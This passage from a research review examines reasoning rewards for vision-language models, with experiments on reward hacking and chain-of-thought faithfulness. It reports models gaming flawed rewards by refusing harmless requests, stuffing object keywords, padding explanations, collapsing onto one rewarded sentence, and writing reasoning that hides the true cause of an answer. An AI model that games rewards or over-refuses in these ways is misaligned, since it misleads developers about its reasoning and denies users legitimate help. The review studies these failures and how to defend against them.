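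Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is correct needs no extra computation, but it gives no feedback on reasoning for questions the model always gets wrong, where such feedback might help most. Reversing this gate, so that the answer is rewarded only if the judge approves the reasoning, would be risky with a lenient but imperfect judge. A judge that accepts 95% of true descriptions would cancel the reward for 5% of correct, well-grounded answers.

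Another option is to centre the reasoning score within the correct rollouts, as Jia and colleagues' ranking reward does. A correct rollout earns 1 + (s_i − s̄), where s_i is its reasoning score and s̄ is the mean score of the correct rollouts. Suppose two rollouts are right, with reasoning scores of 1 and 0, and two are wrong. A gated sum with equal weights gives rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the weaker correct rollout has an advantage of +0.30. Centring gives 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which reduces that advantage to 0. With centring, the judge can't increase the rewards of all the correct rollouts by raising all their scores equally. If only one rollout is right, the reasoning term is zero. If all are right, centring makes no difference, because GRPO already subtracts the mean.

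Jia and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of centring, because their ranking judge differed from the separate-scoring judge in other ways too.

### Trust weights that fade during training

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, adjust the reasoning reward's weight for each question. Their method, Trust-GRPO, compares the average reasoning score of the rollouts with right answers, μ_c, with that of the rollouts with wrong answers, μ_w:

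γ = 1 if μ_c ≥ μ_w, otherwise e^(μ_c − μ_w)

R_i = R_answer + γ α e^(−step/T) R_reasoning

Here α sets the overall weight of the reasoning reward and T is the total number of training steps. The second exponential shifts the emphasis towards the answer over time. If the judge's scores average 0.8 for wrong answers and 0.6 for right ones, γ is e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, so the judge keeps most of its influence even though it favours wrong answers. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, γ can't fall below 0.37. The second exponential also ends at 0.37, so the reasoning reward never disappears.

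The comparison measures whether the judge agrees with the answer reward, not whether the judge is right about the reasoning. On the bar chart, suppose two rollouts misread the bars as 30 and 60 and answer 30, while two others read the bars correctly but subtract incorrectly and answer 25. A perfect judge of grounding would score them 0, 0, 1 and 1, the opposite of the answer reward. Trust-GRPO would then set γ, its trust in the judge, to the lowest value because the judge caught an error that the answer reward missed.

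Neither adjustment helps when every answer in a group is right. There is no μ_w to compare with, and any factor that multiplies all the reasoning scores cancels when GRPO divides by σ. The fading factor therefore doesn't change the advantages in such a group unless it reaches zero.

Trust-GRPO nevertheless improved accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the following variants. The averages cover the six benchmarks they score as percentages.

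| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 68.2 |
| Plain sum of answer and reasoning rewards | 67.4 |
| Sum with fading | 69.1 |
| Sum with fading and trust weight | 70.3 |
| Same, with an untrained judge | 68.5 |

Simply adding the rewards together erased the small gain from answer-only training. This version scored 67.4 on MathVista, compared with 69.9 for answer-only training and 71.3 for the full method. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model over-exploited the reasoning reward. If their formulas match their code, fading and trust weights can only help in groups with mixed results or on questions whose answer reward isn't simply right or wrong. Differences of one or two points are no larger than the unexplained gap between Jia and colleagues' two answer-only runs.

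The trust weight needs no extra model calls, but building the judge takes a lot of compute. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 470,331 responses from an earlier training run on criteria including logic, consistency and redundancy. Fan and colleagues kept 156,703 of these to train a three-billion-parameter judge, which then scores every rollout. With an untrained version of that judge, the method barely beat answer-only GRPO.

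### Five signals without an answer reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, remove the answer reward altogether. Their method, SR-MCR, scores each response on five signals between 0 and 1 and adds them with weights λ_k:

R = Σ λ_k s_k, where λ_k = exp(α Relia_k) / Σ_j exp(α Relia_j)

Relia_k estimates how reliable signal k is, and α sets how sharply the weights favour reliable signals. The table shows how much the average score on six benchmarks fell when Zhang and colleagues removed each signal.

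| Signal | How the program computes it | Drop, 3B model | Drop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Similarity in meaning between the reasoning and the answer | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Lexical | Word overlap between the reasoning and the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-redundancy | Share of word pairs that don't repeat | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Visual | Match between things the text mentions and regions of the image | 2.6 | 2.9 |
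| Step coherence | Whether each step follows from the one before | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Removing the semantic, lexical and non-redundancy signals together lowered the 7B model's score by only 0.7 points, less than removing non-redundancy alone did. This is hard to explain if each signal contributes independently, and suggests that the differences between these runs are partly noise.

A signal's reliability can be measured by its correlation with accuracy on a small labelled set, its stability during training, or the inverse of its variance. Inverse variance is a questionable measure because it gives the most weight to signals that score every response nearly the same, and these signals hardly distinguish one response from another. The paper's two ablations, on the signals and on the optimisation method, do not compare reliability weights with equal weights.

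SR-MCR avoids the problem of the solved question because its loss neither subtracts the group mean nor divides by σ. It multiplies the reward by a "cooling" factor and uses the product as the strength of the update:

R_adj = R × sigmoid(5 (ℓ − 0.1))

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens and the constants are the paper's example settings. A reward of 0.95 then gives 95% of the push that a reward of 1 gives. However, the loss directly reinforces every response with a positive reward, right or wrong. The cooling factor is meant to suppress overconfident responses, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as close to zero for them. At the example settings, though, a response the model was completely certain of still keeps 38% of its reward. Removing the factor lowered the average by 1.8 points at both model sizes.

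Training requires no labels, but the program has to run separate models for sentence similarity, object detection, image-text matching and logical entailment. The 7B model's average rose from 74.8 to 81.4, and its MMMU score from 50.3 to 67.6. But Zhang and colleagues also use the reward after training to choose among several sampled responses, so part of the gain may come from that selection.

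## How models learn to game these rewards

Many of the ways a model could earn these rewards without reasoning better are known mainly from argument rather than measurement. A model could satisfy a lenient judge with a vague description, or include the answer in text meant for a solver. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models game their rewards in practice by training models on rewards with known flaws and having a much larger model inspect the responses.

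### Three flawed rewards

The models belong to the open Qwen3-VL family and have 2, 4, 8 or 32 billion parameters (2B to 32B). Most experiments use safety questions, which pair an image with a request that the model should answer if it is harmless and refuse if it is dangerous. Each model first learned from worked examples, and this starting version is kept for later comparison. Each model then trained with GRPO on 649 requests, with eight rollouts per request. The test set has 239 harmless requests and 81 risky ones.

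The first reward, called outcome-only, searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and looks up a payoff.

| Request | Response refuses | Response answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3 | −3 |

The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word, adds 0.1 for answers longer than five words, and penalises heavy repetition. It does not check an answer's content. A six-word reply that ignores a harmless request earns 1.54, while a helpful reply of 100 words earns 0.60.

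The rewards also favour refusing when in doubt. If the model estimates the probability of danger at p, its expected reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the requests are risky. Before the adjustments for length, a model that ignored the image and refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. A model that judged every request correctly would average about 2.04, so refusing everything is a good strategy only for a model that can't tell risky requests from safe ones.

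The second reward shrinks these payoffs and adds a score for using the words of a reference answer:

k = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words therefore gets half of the three points.

The third reward also checks the response for keywords describing visual evidence. Before training, a large model listed the objects, people and actions visible in each image, about 19 items on average. A response earns up to 0.75 points for mentioning listed items and loses points for content words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

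The evaluator, Qwen3-VL-235B, plays no part in training on the safety questions. It receives the image, the request, the correct risk label, a reference response and the trained model's response, and decides whether the trained model's response games the reward. The gaming rate is the share of responses that it labels as gaming. Yao and colleagues also calculate the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the gaming rate among only those responses that earn more reward than the starting model's response to the same request. If this rate is higher than the overall gaming rate, the gains in reward are concentrated on gamed responses.

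### What the rewards produced

The table shows the gaming rate on the safety questions, in percent.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With answer matching | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With answer matching and keyword evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models gamed less under every reward, but increasing size did not eliminate the problem. The evaluator also compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, scoring them from 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, it rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses worse than before training. With answer matching, it rated 26.4% worse, although the average score rose slightly.

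Answer matching seems to help because a refusal of a harmless request contains few of the reference answer's words. The new rewards for refusing and answering would not do much on their own, since they only raise the value of p above which refusing gets the higher reward from 0.33 to 0.36. Some of the improvement may come from the evaluation, because the evaluator also reads a reference response and may favor a model trained to use the words of such references.

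Gaming became more common when Yao and colleagues added requests that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly risky. For the 2B model, the gaming rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with keyword evidence. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, so the model scores highest by refusing these requests regardless of what the image shows.

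With the first two rewards, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall gaming rate for both the smallest and the largest model. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures and doesn't just leave old ones in place. Their measure can't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was already a failure. If the starting and trained models both refuse a harmless request and the trained model's refusal is shorter, the word penalty gives that refusal a higher reward, and an old failure counts as newly rewarded. The finding that 54.9% of responses got worse is stronger evidence that training did damage.

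### Why naming objects pays

The keyword check raised the gaming rate at every model size. According to Yao and colleagues, a model can get the bonus by mentioning objects without using them in its reasoning, which is known as keyword stuffing.

Suppose a response has 20 content words, 10 of which appear neither in the reference nor on the list, and it names none of the 19 listed objects. Adding five of those objects, at one word each, raises the evidence bonus from 0 to 0.38. It also lowers the deduction for unsupported words from 0.80 to 0.64, because they make up a smaller share of the text. The five extra words reduce the reward by 0.05, so the net gain is about 0.5 with no change in the reasoning. For a bar chart, the list might include the bars, the axis and the years, and a response that misread every bar could still mention all of them.

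The evidence that keyword stuffing caused the extra gaming is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. The evaluator's instructions define gaming as generic answers, unnecessary refusals, stock refusals and excessive caution. They don't mention false statements about the image or needless lists of objects. The increase is also small, at 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about seven to eleven of the 320 test requests. But the keyword check probably did some harm, whatever the mechanism, because gaming increased at all four model sizes, and with ambiguous requests included the 2B model's rate was 6.1 points higher with the check than without it.

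### Does the judge's reliability decide the outcome?

Yao and colleagues tried a different evidence check on questions about charts. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B judged from the image whether the response's main claims were grounded, partly grounded or not grounded, and its verdict added 1, 0.25 or −1 to the reward. The gaming rate was 8.5%, compared with 10.0% for answer matching alone. They conclude that visual evidence in a reward helps only if the judge is reliable, and that reliability matters more than the amount of information.

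The paper reports changing only the verifier while holding the intervention fixed, but the task also changed. Many safety requests have several acceptable responses, and refusing is always an option, whereas a chart question usually has one right answer. The two verifiers also give rewards of different sizes and treat refusals differently.

The chart judge also evaluates the result. If it misreads a chart, it makes the same mistake in both roles, so a model that has learned what the judge accepts will look better grounded than it is. All the models involved come from the Qwen family, whose members tended to favour one another's captions in Koyama and colleagues' experiment.

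The 1.5-point fall may also be noise. The paper doesn't give the number of chart questions. Detecting a fall from 10.0% to 8.5% with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take almost 6,000 questions in each of two independent samples, though fewer if both models answered the same questions.

A better comparison would run both checks on both tasks, with the same starting model, the same maximum bonus and several training runs of each kind. People who didn't know which run a response came from would mark each statement about the image as true or false. If reliability decides the outcome, the vision-language judge should reduce false statements on both tasks and the keyword check should not. If the task decides it, both checks should help on charts and fail on safety questions. More runs could give the vision-language judge a deliberate fault, such as accepting any sentence that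 names a visible object. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test bed for text models, in which researchers inject chosen biases into a judge and see which ones lead to gaming.

### Text experiments that change only the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran much of this comparison without images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, changing only the judge that applied them. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of the criteria. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

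At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

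These results support the view that a judge's reliability matters, but they give less reason to expect larger models to game less. Under the weak medical judge, trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, whereas larger models gamed less in Yao and colleagues' experiments. The two rates measure different things, and larger models may have started with fewer failures.

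A strong judge didn't guarantee better responses either. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the untrained one. Training had made the responses more complete but less factually correct. A reliable judge applies the rubric as written, so it can't make up for a rubric that rewards claims regardless of whether they are true. Similarly, a perfect check for object names would still accept a response that names the objects correctly but misreads every bar.

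The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter text model to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute which features of the request had decided the outcome, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation while the model trained on a flawed judge's scores.

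One of the flawed judges tested whether the features cited in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. The judged score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A model trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. The model trained with the flawed judge had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so this judge couldn't penalise the padding. Vision-SR1's reward for descriptions has a similar gap, because it tests whether a description is enough for a solver to answer the question.

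Random errors weakened the training signal but did not teach the model to pad, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that randomly flipped verdicts did little damage. Using a language model as the judge did no harm in this setting. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher. At the same rate of such mistakes, judges that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage in the main experiment as judges that scored too harshly. Generous judges were also more harmful in repeated runs, but the size of the damage varied.

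### One sentence worth five points

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a reward designed to encourage gaming. A response earned 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other text containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for long responses. The scoring was the same for harmless and harmful requests. Template collapse occurs when a model writes the same rewarded sentence for every input.

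GRPO had a gaming rate between 48% and 53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, had rates of 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 48.5% with the 4B model and 45.5% with the 8B model. RLOO training also made 86.1% of the 8B model's responses to harmless requests worse.

RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight produces the rewarded sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. RLOO gives the successful rollout an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it 2.65. GRPO's normalisation therefore limits how strongly the update can reinforce a rollout with an extreme reward.

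The same normalisation makes small rewards larger, as it does with EMO-R3's checks. Yao and colleagues call GRPO the safest choice when nobody knows whether the reward is reliable, but they tested it with a very large reward, so their result doesn't show that GRPO is safer with a reflective reward that has a small weight. GRPO was also the slowest to raise its reward at 2B, and training covered 500 examples only twice, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

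### Three forms of gaming and the patterns in the literature

Yao and colleagues sort the failures by whether the model games the decision, the evidence or the form of the answer. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes three patterns in other vision-language research. The two lists partly overlap.

| What the model games | In the safety experiments | What it could look like on a bar chart | Nearest pattern in the survey |
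|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuses harmless requests | Claims that a clear chart is unreadable | Bypassing the image |
| Evidence | Names visible objects without using them | Mentions the axis and the years, then guesses | Spurious reasoning |
| Form | Repeats one rewarded sentence | Gives every chart the same caption | Gaming a particular metric |

In the survey's first pattern, which mainly concerns correct answers, a model guesses from the wording of the question and invents visual facts to support the guess. A model that refuses every question also ignores the image, but it scores well because of how mistakes are scored, and its response is often wrong.

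The second pattern covers reasoning that contradicts itself, repeats the question to look thorough, or invents an operation that happens to produce the right number. The bad-step response from the introduction, which doubles the first year's rise to get 30, is an example. Keyword stuffing is slightly different, because the objects the model names are usually in the picture.

The third pattern comes from tasks where the model draws a box around an object. Some models learned to shrink the box to a single pixel or stretch it over the whole image, because the metric counted such boxes as hits. Template collapse is similar in that one fixed output works for every input.

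The survey attributes all these patterns to compression, its term for a reward giving the same score to many different behaviours. For example, an answer-only reward gives the same score to the four responses that answer 30. Strong training then favours whichever of the equally rewarded behaviours is easiest to produce.

### Rising scores and what people or the world confirm

The clearest evidence that a model had gamed a reflective reward would be a training run in which a judge's grounding score rose but people found no improvement in the same responses. Xiao and colleagues suspected gaming in their runs with weak judges, but the people who checked the diagram readings looked at the run with the strong judge instead.

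A similar problem occurs in robotics, where task success can be checked objectively. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots that learn from a vision-language model's estimate of their progress on video. When the judge was a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Gemini, the failures were mostly cases of high judged success and low true success, because the robots had found behaviour that looked like progress. For example, a judge might give credit because objects were close together or lined up, although the task wasn't complete. The specialised judge in *SOLE-R1* more often failed by giving rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. These judges scored actions rather than written reasoning, but a judge of descriptions can also make the mistake of accepting a scene that looks nearly right.

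In another partial case of gaming, Xing and colleagues' captioning models learned to write too little or too much, depending on which judge scored them. In June 2026, Xing and colleagues extended their question-answering reward to video and again reported gaming and unstable training with judge-based rewards.

Grounding can also get worse when no judge is involved. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 400 steps on Geometry3K with rewards for the answer and format. In two runs, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy on a separate grounding test rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. The paper calls this decline grounding corrosion, and the benchmark score alone would not have revealed it. A 7B model in the same study improved by 3.5 points on the grounding test, so the loss isn't inevitable.

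### Defences and how much they help

Answer matching, the simplest defence in Yao and colleagues' experiments, reduced the gaming rate by 4.6 to 17.1 points, depending on the size of the model. A stronger judge helped more in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but both the strong and weak judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or matched the topic loosely. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

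Gates are another defence. Tan and colleagues claim that their gated reward reduces gaming, but their ablation doesn't include a run with the same rewards without the gate, so it doesn't show what the gate contributed.

Researchers disagree about whether a judge should score the reasoning as a whole or in parts. Fan and colleagues chose a single overall score because a model can exploit scores for each step by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that one overall score is easier to exploit. Its method, PERCEVAL, does not reward good steps, but looks for words that contribute to a false statement about the image and lowers the advantage of those tokens only. In a response that misreads the 2021 bar as 30, it would discourage the misreading but not the correct subtraction.

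A penalty of this kind doesn't reward a model for repeating true statements, so it avoids the problem that worried Fan and colleagues. A model could still avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. The paper's evidence against gaming is a curve that stayed stable during training, whereas a continuous fall would have suggested that the model was learning to deceive the judge. But a fall could equally mean that the model was making fewer mistakes, and only an independent check of the responses could distinguish the two.

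*Grounding the Score* (2026) has the model declare which visual fact each step relies on. A program compares these declarations with facts extracted from the image and reduces the scores of visual steps if the match is poor. The paper uses the scores to choose among finished responses. If the scores were used in training, a model might learn to declare that a step relies on nothing in the image, because the program leaves the scores of such steps unchanged.

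A developer can also stop training before the gaming gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable it found those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, it stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

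For box-drawing tasks, the survey by Wang and colleagues lists defences against specific tricks, such as penalising oversized boxes or requiring closer overlap with the true box as training goes on. A developer can also audit the judge before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. To audit a reward on descriptions, the developer would give the judge accurate, false, vague and padded descriptions of the same images, and count how often it ranks a worse description above a better one.

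## What a high consistency score says about faithfulness

This kind of audit shows whether a judge can tell accurate descriptions from false ones. A judge could pass it perfectly even if its scores don't measure faithfulness, which depends on how the model arrived at its answer. In the cued response from the introduction, the model read the bars and subtracted correctly, but its answer came from the earlier reader's remark. Any reward based on the text has the same problem.

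### Why identical text earns identical rewards

The argument has three premises.

1. The training program computes the reward from the image, the question and the text of the response.
2. Two models can write the same text for different internal reasons, as the cued response and an honest subtraction show.
3. Whether the text is faithful depends on those internal reasons.

The first two premises imply that both models earn the same reward on this question, or the same average reward if the judge's verdicts vary at random. Only one of the models is faithful, by the third premise, so the reward can't favour the faithful one. It can still favour grounded, sound and consistent text, because a judge can check those properties by comparing the text with the image or comparing parts of the text with each other.

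The first premise holds for most of the judges, solvers and fact lists described so far. It does not hold for rewards that compare the model's probabilities given the whole image with its probabilities given a masked image, but these rewards measure dependence on the image, not on the reasoning.

GRPO compares rollouts from a single model, but this doesn't ensure that it rewards faithful reasoning. The update makes a high-reward text more likely by strengthening whatever in the model produced it. If the text was based on the earlier reader's remark, the update can strengthen the model's reliance on such remarks.

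### How training could favour the faithful route anyway

Training could still produce faithful reasoning as a side effect. To satisfy a good judge of grounding, the model has to get 40 and 70 from the chart. Once it has written those numbers down, the subtraction is easy and the earlier reader's remark adds little. Reasoning faithfully could then become the easiest way to answer, even if the judge never detects an unfaithful response.

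Whether copying the earlier reader earns more reward than reading the chart depends on the training data. Suppose the reader is right on 90% of the questions and the model reads charts correctly on 80%. Copying then earns more. If their errors are independent, both are right on 72% of the questions, and on those the copied answer can also come with flawless reasoning. If the reader were right only half the time, copying would earn less. Ma and Lin's training on swapped clips worked this way, by making the misleading source unreliable. Such training removes a false influence on the answer, but it doesn't teach the model to report one that remains.

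A developer can also force part of the answer's dependence on the description by giving the finished system's solver only the question and the description. Any information from the image then has to reach the answer through the description. Vision-SR1 withholds the image only in its second training pass, and its finished model has the image when it answers.

Even always hiding the image from the solver guarantees only the link from the description to the answer. The solver can still use a remark in the question or copy an answer that leaked into the description. A leaked answer does determine the solver's reply, but a reader can't tell how the model reached that answer.

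### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Testing whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced the tests that most later work builds on. The early answering test cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately. The added mistakes test puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there. The filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols. If the answer stays the same, the model may have written the reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

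Here is how two models might respond to such changes on the bar chart.

| Change | Model that relies on its reasoning | Model that copies the earlier reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning before the subtraction | 30, if the step is easy | 30 |
| Change 40 to 50 in the reasoning | 20, unless it rechecks the chart | 30 |
| Replace the reasoning with "..." | 30, if it can do the sum silently | 30 |
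| Change the earlier reader's 30 to 45 | 30 | 45 |

Only the last change reliably separates the two models. A model that can read the chart at a glance looks like a copier when the reasoning is removed, and a careful model that notices the planted mistake gives the same answer as a copier.

Lanham and colleagues found that the amount of after-the-fact reasoning varied considerably between tasks and did not correspond to how much reasoning improved accuracy. Reasoning mattered most on AQuA and LogiQA, perhaps because the models could not do these tasks well without it. This supports the idea that when a task is difficult, reasoning faithfully is easier than reasoning unfaithfully. The effect may therefore fade in more capable models, which may not need to write out steps that weaker models depend on.

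Balasubramanian and colleagues' hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in responses that had failed the hint test, and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed.

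The two tests measure different things, because reasoning can help produce an answer while leaving out another influence on it, and an explanation can name the true influences without having helped produce the answer. By the definition used so far, only the reasoning in the first case could count as faithful, and only if the omitted influence was minor.

### Changing the image

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to pictures. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each picture, and eight open models answered the same question about both versions. The researchers measured how much the answer probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). A small language model then checked whether the explanations mentioned the object. If explanations reflect the evidence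 that affects the answer, they should mention the object more often when removing it changes the probabilities more. The main measure is the correlation between the size of that change and whether the explanation mentions the object.

| Order | Everyday questions (A-OKVQA) | Does this sentence follow from the image? (SNLI-VE) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Answer, then explanation | 0.30 | 0.26 |

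The explanation written after the answer scored higher for all eight models on both datasets, although it can't have produced the answer. It can only be a better report of what influenced the answer, and it isn't a very good one, because a correlation of 0.30 means the size of the shift accounts for about 9% of the variation in mentions.

Part of the gap may also be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. The answer probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B, the only model they tested this way, still shifted by 0.035 when it answered first and by 0.079 when it reasoned first, which is 36% and 57% of the shifts after a real removal. A model that reasons first writes new text for each picture, and any difference in the text can shift the answer probabilities. Shifts unrelated to the missing object would lower the correlation.

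A simpler score in the same study is much higher, between 0.86 and 0.96 for every model, but it means little. It counts a failure only if removing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanations don't mention the object. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, removing the object changed its top answer in only 9% of the 500 control pictures, so explanations that never mentioned the object would have scored about 0.91. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

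Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models of that kind in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, and the enlarged crop becomes part of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues either had GPT-4o insert mistakes in the text or replaced each crop with one from the wrong place. The table shows how many points accuracy fell after each change on V*-Bench, the test of finding small details.

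| Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 17.8 | 3.7 |

The first two models got nearly the same score with the wrong crops, even though the crops looked like evidence. They still had the original image, so they didn't need the crops to answer.

Liu and colleagues trained the third model with a sufficiency reward for the crops. A larger vision-language model had to answer the question from the crops alone, and the training program multiplied the result by

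r_m = (group's average number of image tokens in crops) / (this rollout's number)

The second factor favours small crops. Without it, the model learned to "zoom in" on nearly the whole image, which is always sufficient to answer the question. But the formula has no upper limit, so a tiny crop would earn a very large bonus if the judge answered correctly by luck.

After this training, GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of the V*-Bench questions from the crops, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, the closest comparison. The model's reliance on the crops grew much less. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, or seven questions out of 191, about a fifth of the drop from mistakes in the text. On two sets of very high-resolution images, the average drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, which could be chance. This fits the argument above, since the training rewarded sufficient evidence and mainly improved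 that.

A measure can be named for faithfulness but measure grounding. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use "visual faithfulness" for whether the steps that describe the image match it, as judged by other vision-language models. When they had models rewrite the steps that failed, false descriptions decreased but answer accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that the false steps did not determine many of the answers, unless the rewriting spoiled as many answers as it fixed.

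### Scrambling the reasoning

Researchers have also turned interventions into training rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that answer-only training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning matters to the answer, and they proposed two such rewards. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is higher when cutting the reasoning short changes the probability of the answer. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) rewards reasoning that leads another model to the same answer whether or not that model also sees the question.

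Yu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) found in *CRoS* that a model can game rewards of this kind. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, on text puzzles. Its reasoning averaged 350 tokens with a reward for early answering and 316 with a reward for CIR, compared with 1,890 under answer-only training. Fewer than a third of the shorter responses explicitly derived their answer. The researchers' explanation is that reasoning with little useful information leaves the model closer to guessing, so its answer changes easily when some of the text is cut.

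Adding mistakes also had the side effect of penalizing self-correction, because a model that corrects a planted error keeps its answer and loses the reward. After training with this reward, 12% of responses contained self-correction, compared with 18% after answer-only training. On number puzzles, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

Their own method changes only the order of the steps. The program splits the reasoning at line breaks and shuffles the lines twice, keeping only orders that differ substantially from the original. A frozen copy of the starting model then estimates how probable the response's answer is after the original reasoning, s, and after each scrambled version, s̃. The score is

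F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(s̃)

where ℓ is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 after the original and 0.60 and 0.50 after the two scrambled versions. Then F is −0.05 − (−0.60) = 0.55. If the order made no difference, F would be 0.

The program ranks the correct rollouts in a group by F and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −0.3 to +0.3. With four correct rollouts, the rewards are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Wrong answers get nothing from this term, and correct answers also get 1, plus 0.2 for the format. When Yu, Chen and colleagues used the raw scores instead of the ranking, with a larger weight, average accuracy fell below that of answer-only training.

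The model was trained on number grids and puzzles about family and work relationships, then tested on five other kinds of logic puzzles and games. The first two columns show its accuracy on 100 and on 500 questions of each kind. The third shows how often its reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint that had changed its answer, and the last shows how often it gave in to hints.

| Training | Accuracy, 100 each | Accuracy, 500 each | Hint acknowledged | Gave in to hint |
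|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 35.9 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Answer-only | 41.8 | 43.6 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 34.3 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0 | 41.9 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| SR | 43.8 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 44.9 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The gain in accuracy is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. The lead over answer-only training was 5.0 points on the smaller test but 1.3 points on the larger one. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead was 2.0 points.

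Another model checked whether the reasoning behind each answer was correct. With one attempt per question, CRoS produced a correct answer with correct reasoning 19.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for answer-only training. With both methods, about 42% of the correct answers had correct reasoning, the same share as before training. CRoS did better when the model had many attempts, and with the larger model the share rose from 46% to 51%.

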